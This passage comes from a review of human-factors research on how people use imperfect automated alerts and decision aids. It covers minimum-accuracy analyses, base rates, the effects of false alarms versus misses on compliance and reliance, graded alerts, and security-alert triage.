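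Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers work in two separate steps, or that they judge a marked spot exactly as they would one they found themselves. Their second model, the equivalent of the detection equation given earlier, therefore makes no assumption about how the marks influence the reader. They apply it to each kind of cancer separately, which gives readers a miss rate of 18.9% in the example. Using only the averages across all cancers would give 17.5%, because the software fails most often on the difficult cancers, where its marks help most. If difficult cancers made up 20% of cases instead of 10%, as they might in a trial, readers would miss 23.5%. A trial's miss rate must therefore be adjusted for the mix of cases before it is applied to ordinary practice.

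In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) varied whether the information monitored by a person and an automated alarm was dependent, partially independent or fully independent. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with the alarm's help while doing an easy or a difficult tracking task. The more the information overlapped, the lower the combined sensitivity of the person and the alarm. The alarm did not always do more good than harm, particularly when there was more overlap, which the experimenters thought was probably closer to real life. A leak alarm that uses the same meters as the controller may have this problem. An alarm with its own sensors would be less likely to have it, and could improve detection more even if it were somewhat less accurate.

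### How far real people fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to ideal use of an automated aid. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of random colored dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. They did this with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). The participants knew the aid's accuracy and learned after each image whether their answer was correct.

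With orange counted as the event, participants' hit rate rose from about 0.82 without the aid to 0.90 with it, and their false-alarm rate fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. Their d′ rose by 0.54 on average. The aid alone would have had a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' aided d′ with what seven ways of combining the two judgments would have achieved.

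| Way of combining the judgments | Participants' d′ compared with it |
|---|---|
| Add the two sources' evidence, weighted by ability | 1.00 lower |
| Add the two sources' evidence, weighted equally | 0.92 lower |
| Use the two ideal cutoffs with a yes/no aid | 0.69 lower |
| Answer "event" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 lower |
| Leave every decision to the better of the two | 0.29 lower |
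| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 lower |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 0.27 higher |

On average, participants would have done better if every decision had been left to either the participant or the aid, whichever was more accurate. This was usually the aid. Their performance differed by 0.11 from what would be expected if they had followed the aid in 93% of disagreements, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

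Even tossing a coin to choose between their own judgment and the aid's would have given participants better results than working unaided, because the aid was much more accurate than they were. At the average rates above, this would give a d′ of about 2.4, compared with 2 for the person alone. With an aid that was right only 60% of the time, tossing a coin would reduce the person's d′ to about 1.2.

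The participants' cutoffs explain part of the shortfall. The ideal cutoffs were about 1.19 on either side of zero, but participants used roughly −0.54 and 0.60, about half the ideal distance from zero. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which could have helped participants decide when to overrule it, but they improved no more with this number than without it. Bartlett and McCarley also found no clear evidence that awarding points for correct answers helped. In a separate study, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, they changed how the aid displayed its judgments, and this had no effect either.

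Pairs of people combine their judgments more efficiently than a person and an aid do, according to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*. This suggests that part of the difficulty of using an aid comes from something other than combining two opinions.

Results were worse in more realistic tasks than in the dot experiments. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to the coin-toss rule, even when the experimenters varied how common knives were or when the aid gave its judgment. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed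 the same person. Participants who used a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their performance was also closest to the least efficient rules.

The shortfall grows as the aid improves. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 60% aid did not improve performance, but it could not have helped much, and participants' low reliance on it was close to ideal. The two better aids helped, but much less than they could have. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found the largest shortfalls with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, where people had most to gain from help. A better alert can therefore help people detect more than a worse one would, even though they miss out on a larger share of its potential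 benefit.

Two habits could produce these results. People may move their cutoffs too little, in which case they would still overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence was strong. Or they may follow the aid in some cases and ignore it in others, regardless of their own evidence. Both explanations fitted the dot experiments about equally well. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023), Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues compared them in a task with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty, and found that a mixture of the two fitted best. Teaching people to move their cutoffs further would therefore solve only part of the problem, because in some cases they don't combine the aid's judgment with their own evidence.

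## How accurate the alert must be

In Meyer and Kuchar's model, an alert harms people only if they are more accurate than it is and give it too much weight, so the accuracy an alert needs would depend on who receives it. Designers still want a single figure to aim for, and researchers have tried to find one by combining the results of past experiments.

### The search for a minimum

Wickens and Dixon (2007) made the best-known attempt to determine how accurate an alert must be. They collected 16 studies that compared performance with and without an imperfect alert or similar aid. People had the same raw information in both conditions and knew the aid could be wrong. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes this method and then repeats the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

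The studies provided 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored each as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for more extreme results. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's percent correct, the share of all cases in which it was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below 70%, an aid seemed more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

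Rein and colleagues dropped several of these studies, some because they had no comparable unaided condition, and added three others. This left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Their line was

effect size = 7.11 × share correct − 4.64

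which crosses zero at 65%. To see how much this figure depended on the particular comparisons they had, they redrew the sample at random a million times. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%.

The aid's percent correct explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, or 13% without the two largest effects. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between the benefit and the aid's hit rate or positive predictive value. Higher false-alarm rates seemed to go with smaller benefits, but this trend reversed without four influential comparisons.

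Their data show why neither 70% nor 65% is a law. Aids with nearly the same percent correct had very different effects:

| Task | Aid's percent correct | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | 2.9 and 3.2 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.1 |
| Operating an unmanned aircraft | 64% | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| Simulated flight | 60% | −2.4 to 0.4 |

All nine negative effects in the analysis came from the unmanned-aircraft and simulated-flight studies, which the same research group ran with very similar tasks. Without these two studies, there would be no crossover. Participants in both did several tasks at once, and the effects are for their performance on a secondary task. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, they did better with the aid, although those aids were all right at least 67% of the time. The crossover may therefore depend on divided attention as much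 as on accuracy.

Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75% correct, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. They note that people may keep relying on a less accurate aid even if they would do better ignoring it.

### Why percent correct misleads

The alert in the earlier worked example sounded for 60 of 100 events and stayed silent for 9,405 of 9,900 non-events, so it was correct in 94.65% of cases. A broken alert that never sounded would be correct in 99%. Both figures are far above 70%, but only the working alert can help a watchful person detect more events (85 instead of 70).

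Compared with a system that never sends an alert, a working system gives one more correct answer for every true alert and one fewer for every false alert. It is therefore correct more often only if more than half of its alerts are true. Many systems that could be useful fail this test, including the sepsis system described earlier, most of whose alerts were false.

One aid in Rein and colleagues' data detected only 40% of events, and only 40% of its alerts were true. It was correct 95% of the time, slightly less often than an aid that never sounded would have been. People still did better with this aid than without it, with effect sizes of 0.4 and 0.5.

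Percent correct also doesn't show whether an alert's errors are false alarms or missed events. The simulated-flight study used two aids that were each correct 60% of the time. The first sounded for every event but also for 80% of non-events. The second never raised a false alarm but sounded for only 20% of events. A pilot would need to check nearly every alert from the first aid, and to keep looking for events when the second was silent.

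### How the base rate changes an alert's meaning

Like predictive values, an alert's percent correct depends on the base rate. The calculation for predictive values is simplest with odds:

odds that an alert is true = odds of an event × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, the odds of an event are 1 to 99. The hit rate of 0.60 is 12 times the false-alarm rate of 0.05, so the odds that an alert is true are 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%. The table shows this probability for the same alert at other base rates.

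| Base rate | Alerts that are true | Alert's percent correct | Percent correct if it never sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 77.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 57% | 91.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 11% | 94.65% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 95.0% | 99.99% |

As events become rarer, the percentage of an aid's judgments that are correct rises, but the percentage of its alerts that are true falls toward zero. In many laboratory studies, researchers make events common so that they can collect enough of them. An aid that was 80% correct in the laboratory could therefore raise mostly false alarms in the workplace, where events are rarer.

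This problem is extreme for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites Axelsson as showing that even highly accurate detectors raise too many false alarms when attacks are rare. It also cites measurements from one large operation in which only about one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack. Analysts who face so many false alarms may suppress whole classes of alerts or skim them by severity, which creates gaps that attackers can exploit.

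If a second detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% screened a million of these alerts, it would pass on 99 of the 100 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the alerts it passed on would be true, but analysts would have 99% fewer to check. For half of them to be true, the second detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Analysts would need that lower rate only if about 100 checks were too many to find one attack.

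Schuler's (2024) meta-analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people acted on alerts or silences without checking them more often when those signals were more likely to be right, and checked other information more often when the aid performed worse. The meta-analysis doesn't establish whether people did better with the aid than without it, but it may help explain why Rein and colleagues found no relation between positive predictive value and benefit. If people check more when many alerts are false, the false alarms may take up their time without causing them to miss more events.

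### Which cases to count

Rein and colleagues wanted a minimum accuracy for judging the Conflict Probe, a tool for air traffic controllers. The probe uses aircraft speeds, headings and flight plans to predict, up to 20 minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other. Engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centers, counting a conflict when two aircraft came within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time. Controllers had prevented most conflicts in the real traffic, so the engineers shifted the flights' times to create new ones.

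The engineers also had to decide which harmless pairs of aircraft to count. For Washington, they included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet. When Rein and colleagues counted all the correct silences for such pairs, the best versions of the probe were correct in 95% to 97% of cases across the two centers, well above the 65% criterion and its confidence interval. They then left out correct silences and divided the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. By this measure, the best versions scored 19% to 33%, below the interval.

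Neither calculation is satisfactory. Few controllers would worry about two aircraft that are 24 miles and 3,000 feet apart, so the absence of an alert about them adds no information. But the absence of an alert about a pair that will pass six miles apart could save a controller some work. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs to count.

Even by the generous calculation, the probe was correct in 95% of cases, while one that never sounded would have been correct in about 98%, because the rates for Chicago imply that about 1.7% of the pairs were conflicts.

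Positive predictive value avoids the problem because it counts only the times the alert sounds. In the Washington test, improvements to the probe cut false alarms from about nine per hit to about four. Percent correct also rose, from 92% to 96%, but controllers would notice the drop in false alarms far more.

Rein and colleagues worried that experienced controllers already detect conflicts so well that even an alert that was correct 80% or 90% of the time might make them worse at it. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, 2016) set out to test with eight controllers how reliable the probe needed to be. Errors in the setup kept them from varying its reliability as planned, and the controllers used a probe that was less reliable than the one in service.

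The probe still helped the controllers, though they used it only when its alerts appeared on the main radar display. They then took less than half as long, on average, to correct a poor altitude instruction as when alerts appeared only on the assistant's display. Because they ignored the alerts there, the comparison is close to one between having an alert and having none. Observers' ratings suggested that alerts on the main display also made controllers less aware of the traffic, because they reacted to alerts instead of looking for conflicts themselves. The study suggests that a fairly unreliable alert can help experts, but with eight people and one level of reliability, it can't establish how reliable an alert must be to help.

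### Experiments on either side of the limit

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, compared alarms ranging from just below the supposed limit to well above it. They asked 65 students to watch engine gauges for failures in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm. The other four each had an alarm that detected 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of failures and raised no false alarms.

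All four groups with alarms did better on the gauges than the group without one, and the group with the best alarm did best. The students with the worst alarm had to use more attention to get this benefit, and they did worse on one of the other tasks.

The percentages in this experiment are hit rates, so they leave out the periods when nothing was wrong and the alarm was rightly silent. Counting those periods would give even the worst alarm a higher percent correct, perhaps well above 70%. The result therefore contradicts Wickens and Dixon less directly than it first appears to, but it still shows that an alarm can miss nearly a third of failures and be helpful.

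Onnasch and colleagues also describe an experiment with the opposite result. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson gave people controlling an unmanned aircraft an alarm that was 60% reliable and tended to miss events. They performed worse on the monitored task than people without an alarm, even though they looked at it more, so complacency can't easily explain the result. Rein and colleagues left the experiment out of their analysis because they did not consider its unaided condition comparable enough.

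The accuracy that an alert needs also depends on how easily a person can check it. In a search task, a cue points to the object that a computer takes to be the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of such searches. If inspecting each of n objects takes T seconds, and responding and confirming the target take another a seconds, then

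average search time without a cue = a + nT/2

because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half of the objects. With a correct cue they inspect only one, which takes a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds, and a perfect cue reduced the search from ten seconds to five.

Suppose a person always recognizes a wrong cue and then searches as usual. With these numbers, a wrong cue wastes a third of a second and a correct one saves about five seconds. The cue would save time overall if it were right more than about 6% of the time. A cue that was right 83% of the time would reduce the average search to just under six seconds.

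But people don't always recognize wrong cues. Warden and colleagues had 56 people search a room for one of 48 objects, either unaided or with a cue in an augmented-reality headset. The cue was an arrow, a small map or a picture of the target, and for one group it was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map, which showed where to look, worked better overall than the picture. However, when the most effective cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow it without examining the object carefully. The cue that saves the most time can therefore cause more errors than a less helpful cue with the same accuracy.

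### Graded alerts

A yes/no alert doesn't show how strong its evidence is. A graded alert, which researchers also call a likelihood alarm, has several thresholds instead of one and a different message for each range of evidence. The person can then require less evidence of their own after a strong warning than after a weak one.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested such an alert in a simulated subway checkpoint. Participants searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, and 30% of the bags contained one. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The table is calculated from Zhou's settings for the least and most accurate aids. It shows how often each message should appear and how often a bag with that message should contain a forbidden item.

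| Alert and message | 70% aid: images per 100 | 70% aid: with a forbidden item | 90% aid: images per 100 | 90% aid: with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: "Danger" | 42 | 50% | 34 | 79% |
| Yes/no: "Safe" | 58 | 16% | 66 | 5% |
| Graded: "Danger" | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Graded: "Warning" | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Graded: "Safe" | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

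With the 70% aid, the graded messages separate bags that are probably dangerous from doubtful ones, and 64 of every 100 images get one of the two intermediate messages. With the 90% aid, only 16 of every 100 do, so grading adds less.

Even in theory, a graded alert is only modestly better than a yes/no alert. In the earlier example, where the person and the alert each have a d′ of 1, giving the person the alert's full evidence would raise the share of correct decisions only from 74% to 76%. The gain could be larger if grading also helped people learn how much weight to give the alert.

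In Zhou's study, participants' performance with graded and yes/no alerts did not differ significantly when the aid was 70% or 80% accurate. When it was 90% accurate, they did significantly worse with the graded alert, reaching a d′ of only 1.87, while the aid alone would have reached 2.56. Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages caused confusion without adding much information. He recommends graded alerts for less accurate aids and yes/no alerts for more accurate ones.

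The evidence for the recommendation is thin, particularly for the less accurate aids. It consists mainly of interviews and trust ratings that mostly did not differ significantly. Only 18 students took part, six with each level of accuracy, and Zhou excluded another participant for being less accurate than the aid, an outcome the study was meant to measure.

Zhou also reports no unaided condition. With the yes/no alert, participants' d′ was about 70% higher than the 70%-accurate aid's own d′, or roughly 1.8. But Zhou estimates that most of them had an unaided d′ of about 2. If that is right, the aid may have made them slightly worse, even though they did much better with it than it did alone.

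Other attempts to convey likelihood have had small effects. As in the dot experiments described earlier, people in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* used an aid inefficiently even though it gave an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Schuler told some people in advance how likely an aid's alerts and silences were to be right, and they adjusted their behavior slightly faster than people who had to learn this from experience.

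The Conflict Probe also has graded alerts. A red alert means the probe predicts that the aircraft will come too close to each other, and a yellow one means only that the margins around their predicted paths will. The controllers in Willems and colleagues' simulation found the many yellow alerts distracting, and the researchers recommended showing only red ones on the main display. However, yellow alerts appeared on that display only with the older, less accurate version of the probe, so the grading may not have been the only problem. The controllers still wanted some warning of near-conflicts. A weaker grade of alert can be useful, but if it appears too often, it brings back the false alarms that a higher threshold would have prevented.

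### When the person sees only what the alert flags

Zhou tested a third design that hid every image the aid judged safe, so participants could check only the flagged ones. This saves a lot of work. With the 90% aid, a screener would look at 34 images in 100. But nobody can detect an event that the aid misses, so s in the detection equation is zero. The person then detects more events than they would alone only if

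h > u/a

This design does require a minimum hit rate, which differs from person to person. Someone who detects 70% of events alone and 95% of those that an alert flags needs an alert with a hit rate above 74%. The worked example's alert, with a 60% hit rate, would help this person if they kept watching when it gave no warning, but would reduce their detections from 70% to 57% if it hid everything it didn't flag. Zhou's participants seemed to recognize that this design needs an accurate alert. Those with the 70% aid, which would have hidden nine of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, considered the design unacceptable, while those with the 90% aid gave it their highest ratings.

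## What people do when the alert sounds and when it is silent

In the worked example, the same alert helped or harmed people depending on how well they checked its warnings and how watchful they stayed when it was silent. Experimenters study both behaviors by varying how often an alert is wrong and measuring what people do, including where they look and how quickly they react.

### Meyer's prediction

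Joachim Meyer argued that compliance with alerts should rise and fall with the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value), and reliance on silence with the share of silences that are correct (the negative predictive value). Misses should therefore leave compliance unchanged, and false alarms should leave reliance unchanged.

A pipeline controller deciding how to respond to an alarm needs to know how often alarms are true. The number of leaks the software misses doesn't affect that decision, because this time the software has sounded. When the alert sounds, the formula for the best cutoff likewise uses only one predictive value, the positive one, which is the share of alarms that are true.

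The prediction matters to designers choosing a threshold. If Meyer is right, people will respond less readily to an alert with a low threshold, but while it is silent they can safely turn to other work. If false alarms also make people distrust silences, they will keep checking and gain no time for other work.

### An experiment in which false alarms did more harm

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on a target while watching a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. For example, given a safe value of 5,500 and a margin of 800, the student had to work out whether the needle was between 4,700 and 6,300. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

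One group of eight students had no alert, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert sounded for all 40 faults but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. These error rates match those of the two simulated-flight aids described earlier. The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect. The predictive values in the table are calculated from these counts.

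| | No alert | Perfect alert | Miss-prone alert | False-alarm-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Negative predictive value | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Average time to report a fault (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Average time when the alert sounded (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.69 |

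The perfect alert halved response times but did not significantly improve detection, which was already good. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert were significantly worse at telling faults from normal readings than students without an alert. Students with the miss-prone alert were also worse at this, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

As Meyer predicted, misses did not lower compliance. When the alert sounded, students with the miss-prone version responded as quickly as those with the perfect version, while students with the false-alarm-prone version took about four times as long.

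But false alarms also lowered reliance, contrary to the prediction. The false-alarm-prone alert was never wrongly silent, so students could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet they tracked the ball less accurately than students with the perfect alert, even in trials with no fault and no alarm, presumably because they were still looking at the gauge.

The students seldom ignored true alerts. Their rates of agreement with the alert imply that they detected 93% of faults with the false-alarm-prone version and about 96% with the miss-prone version. But students with the false-alarm-prone alert reported a fault in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% for those with the miss-prone alert. They accepted 35% of the false alarms, even though they knew to expect them.

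The false-alarm-prone alert was silent in eight trials, and the miss-prone alert sounded in eight. Students could be certain of the answer in those trials, so they would have done at least as well overall as students without an alert if they had judged the other 72 equally well.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people who hear many false alarms come to see the alert as generally unreliable. The frequent sounds may also have distracted the students, or the students may have been glancing at the gauge to prepare for the next alarm.

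### Where pilots look

In an earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) measured reliance more directly by recording eye movements. For *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, they had 39 student pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for ten system failures. Of the two imperfect alerts, one had three false alarms and one miss, and the other had three misses and one false alarm.

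| | No alert | Perfect alert | Miss-prone alert | False-alarm-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 19% | 11% |
| Seconds before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 | 4.5 | 4 | 16 |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |

Pilots complied with the miss-prone alert as quickly as with the perfect one, but they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots without an alert did. When the false-alarm-prone alert sounded, they were slow to look and then took about seven more seconds to respond, apparently because they were checking whether the alarm was true. Response delays are measured from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots who had no alert.

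The false-alarm-prone alert also saved pilots little effort. They looked at the gauges about as much as pilots without an alert, even though their alert sounded for nearly every failure. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the false alarms had made pilots distrust the alert in general.

In quiet periods, every group detected all the failures, and pilots with any alert responded faster than pilots without one. The imperfect alerts did harm only when pilots were busy inspecting a target. Each pilot had only ten failures to detect, so the percentages for busy periods are imprecise, but the gap between 92% and 42% is large.

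### An experiment in which misses did more harm

Wickens and Colcombe came to the opposite conclusion from the cockpit traffic alerts described at the start. They concluded that misses harmed performance and that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. Twelve pilots used the alert with the higher threshold, and another 12 used the one with the lower threshold. The pilots with the lower threshold detected conflicts better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89 for the others, and their tracking error was about 11% smaller.

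The improvement in d′ is too large to be due to the alert itself, since the two versions were almost equally sensitive. If a pilot's own d′ were about 1.56, Meyer and Kuchar's formula would give a combined d′ of 1.89 with the higher threshold and about 2 with the lower one. Wickens and Colcombe call the improvement somewhat unexplained. They suggest that pilots who trusted the alert less waited longer, and that the aircraft's paths were easier to judge by then. The groups were separate and had only 12 pilots each, so differences between them may also have contributed.

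The evidence about reliance is unclear too. The better tracking suggests that pilots with fewer misses to worry about spent less time watching traffic. Wickens and Colcombe also measured reliance by how slowly pilots detected the conflicts the alert missed. For the yes/no alerts, they report higher reliance with the lower threshold in their results section but lower reliance in their discussion. The experiments had no unaided group, so they can't show whether either alert was better than none.

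### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments compared very different error rates. Lowering the threshold of the traffic alert replaced six misses with six false alarms, and 72% of alerts were still true. Dixon and colleagues compared an alert that made 32 false alarms with one that made 32 misses, and only 56% of the first one's warnings were true. A moderate increase in false alarms can be worth accepting even if a very large one is not. Wickens and Colcombe likewise warned against extending their recommendation to alerts that are mostly false.

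Checking was also easier in the traffic task. A ring on the display marked the three-mile limit, and the aircraft moved slowly, so a pilot who doubted an alert could wait and see. Students watching the gauge had to do mental arithmetic under time pressure, and they could not take back a mistaken report.

Workload probably matters too, since the imperfect alerts for unmanned aircraft did harm only when pilots were busy. But the traffic experiments don't fit this explanation neatly, because false alarms in those experiments slowed pilots' responses only when the tracking task was easy.

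No experiment has varied error rates, ease of checking and workload together, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. The results do not support a general rule that either false alarms or misses are worse.

### Are compliance and reliance independent?

Each imperfect alert in the gauge experiment made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested alerts that made both kinds in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits and decided whether one of them was a 3. In some blocks of trials they worked without cues. In others, a cue appeared before each image. Red indicated that the image contained a 3, and green, the equivalent of silence, indicated that it did not.

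In two groups, 90% of the red cues were right, and the green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the other two groups, the red and green rates were swapped. Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue moved a student's cutoff from where it was without cues.

Students complied with red cues to about the same extent whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were right. They relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no sign of doing so when only 75% were, even though nine out of ten green cues were still right. Reliance on green cues seemed to require a high positive predictive value, meaning a high share of red cues that were right.

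This result weakens the theory that people distrust silences because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Both cues were equally visible here, and students learned after every image whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear.

That distrust hurt the students' performance. In the groups where one cue was right only 75% of the time, students did no better in their last block with cues (d′ = 1.46) than in the preceding block without them (1.41). They would have scored 1.93 by just following the cues.

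*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same one-sided pattern for cutoffs and response times, but not for people's confidence in their answers. The two papers may describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

Fear of misses also seemed to affect how often people checked. In a 2016 experiment with 72 students, Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, let participants see the image again for a small penalty. They told half the students that the task was cancer screening and the other half that it was sorting two types of tissue.

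With one system, 60% of "target" cues and 80% of "no target" cues were right. Students who thought they were screening for cancer often rechecked both kinds of cue, while students who thought they were sorting tissue rechecked far less. With another system, 80% of each kind were right, yet students still rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. The description of the task made little difference with that system, so perceived risk is only part of the explanation.

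Other experiments found no sign that false alarms reduce reliance. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) studied people working with an alarm in a simulated chemical plant. When 90% of alarms were false but 98% of silences were correct, participants who could check the silences almost never did. False alarms may reduce reliance less when silences are almost always correct. However, Manzey and colleagues did not design the experiments to test independence, and the alarms with the fewest false alarms also had the silences that were least often correct.

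The evidence that misses do not reduce compliance is more consistent. It comes from the students watching the gauge, the pilots whose eye movements were recorded and the students searching for digits. A person who has seen an alert miss events may watch more closely between alerts but still respond promptly when it sounds.

### Following, checking, delaying and ignoring

A person who hears an alert can act at once, check it first, delay a response or ignore it. Frequent false alarms can make people respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

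Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 participants in total, to find out when people choose each response. Participants inspected containers of a chemical while ordering supplies. The alarm sounded for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of faultless ones. The experimenters varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how common faulty containers were.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. In the second, they could look at the underlying data, which always revealed the truth but took about eight seconds away from the other task. In the third, checking took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, it took about eight seconds again, but participants had an additional task. The table shows the most common responses to an alarm.

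| Alarms that are true | No way to check | Could check | Could check, with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore nearly all, or follow some | Check | Check |
| 50% | Follow some | Check | Check |
| 70% | Follow | Check | Follow |
| 90% | Follow | Follow | Follow |

When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were true, 16 of the 35 ignored at least 90% of them. Another 16 followed some and ignored others, and three followed nearly all.

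Following some alarms at random is a poor compromise. When 30% of alarms were true, participants who did this followed 47% of them on average. Following that share at random would lead to the right decision after 51% of alarms, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. Ignoring every alarm was better because the experiment penalized misses and unneeded interventions equally. Following every alarm would be better if a miss were more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unneeded intervention, or more than nine times as bad if only 10% of alarms were true.

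A cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable response to an alarm that people can't check. Manzey and colleagues nevertheless recommend that where misses are much more serious, as in power plants or airplanes, organizations require operators to respond to every alarm.

When participants could check whether an alarm was true, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most alarms and made the right decision after 98% of them. When 70% of alarms were true, they were right only 82% of the time, because they more often acted without checking. The less trustworthy alarm led to better decisions, but this depended on a check that always gave the right answer.

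The checking also took time. When at most half of the alarms were true, participants placed an average of 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

Many of these checks were not worthwhile under the experiment's scoring. A participant who placed 75 orders in 13 minutes earned 1.5 points about every ten seconds, and so could have earned roughly 1.2 points in the eight seconds a check took. A right decision was worth four points more than a wrong one, so checking was worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without it was above about 29%. A participant who ignored every alarm when 90% were false would be wrong about only 10% of them.

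Participants were less cautious about intervening unnecessarily. When 90% of alarms were true, they acted on most of them without checking, accepting a 10% risk that the alarm was false. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather make a mistake by following an alarm than by ignoring one.

Participants checked slightly less when checking took longer, but adding another task had a larger effect. They ignored most alarms when 10% were true and followed most of them without checking when 70% were. People who use an alert carefully in a calm period may ignore it or follow it without checking when they are busy.

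### Sorting computer-security alerts

Security analysts also have to decide which alerts are worth pursuing, and false alarms usually far outnumber true ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 52 people, mostly recruited through a university, and analyzed results from 51. Participants reviewed alerts about logins to an account from two distant cities, such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Some were attacks, and others had harmless explanations, such as software that disguises a user's location. Participants had a guide to help them decide which alerts to pass to a senior analyst.

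Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their decisions were correct.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median share of true alerts passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of passed-on alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
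| Median time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms detected fewer attacks on average (69%, compared with 78%), but the difference was not significant. Each person had only seven attacks to find, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

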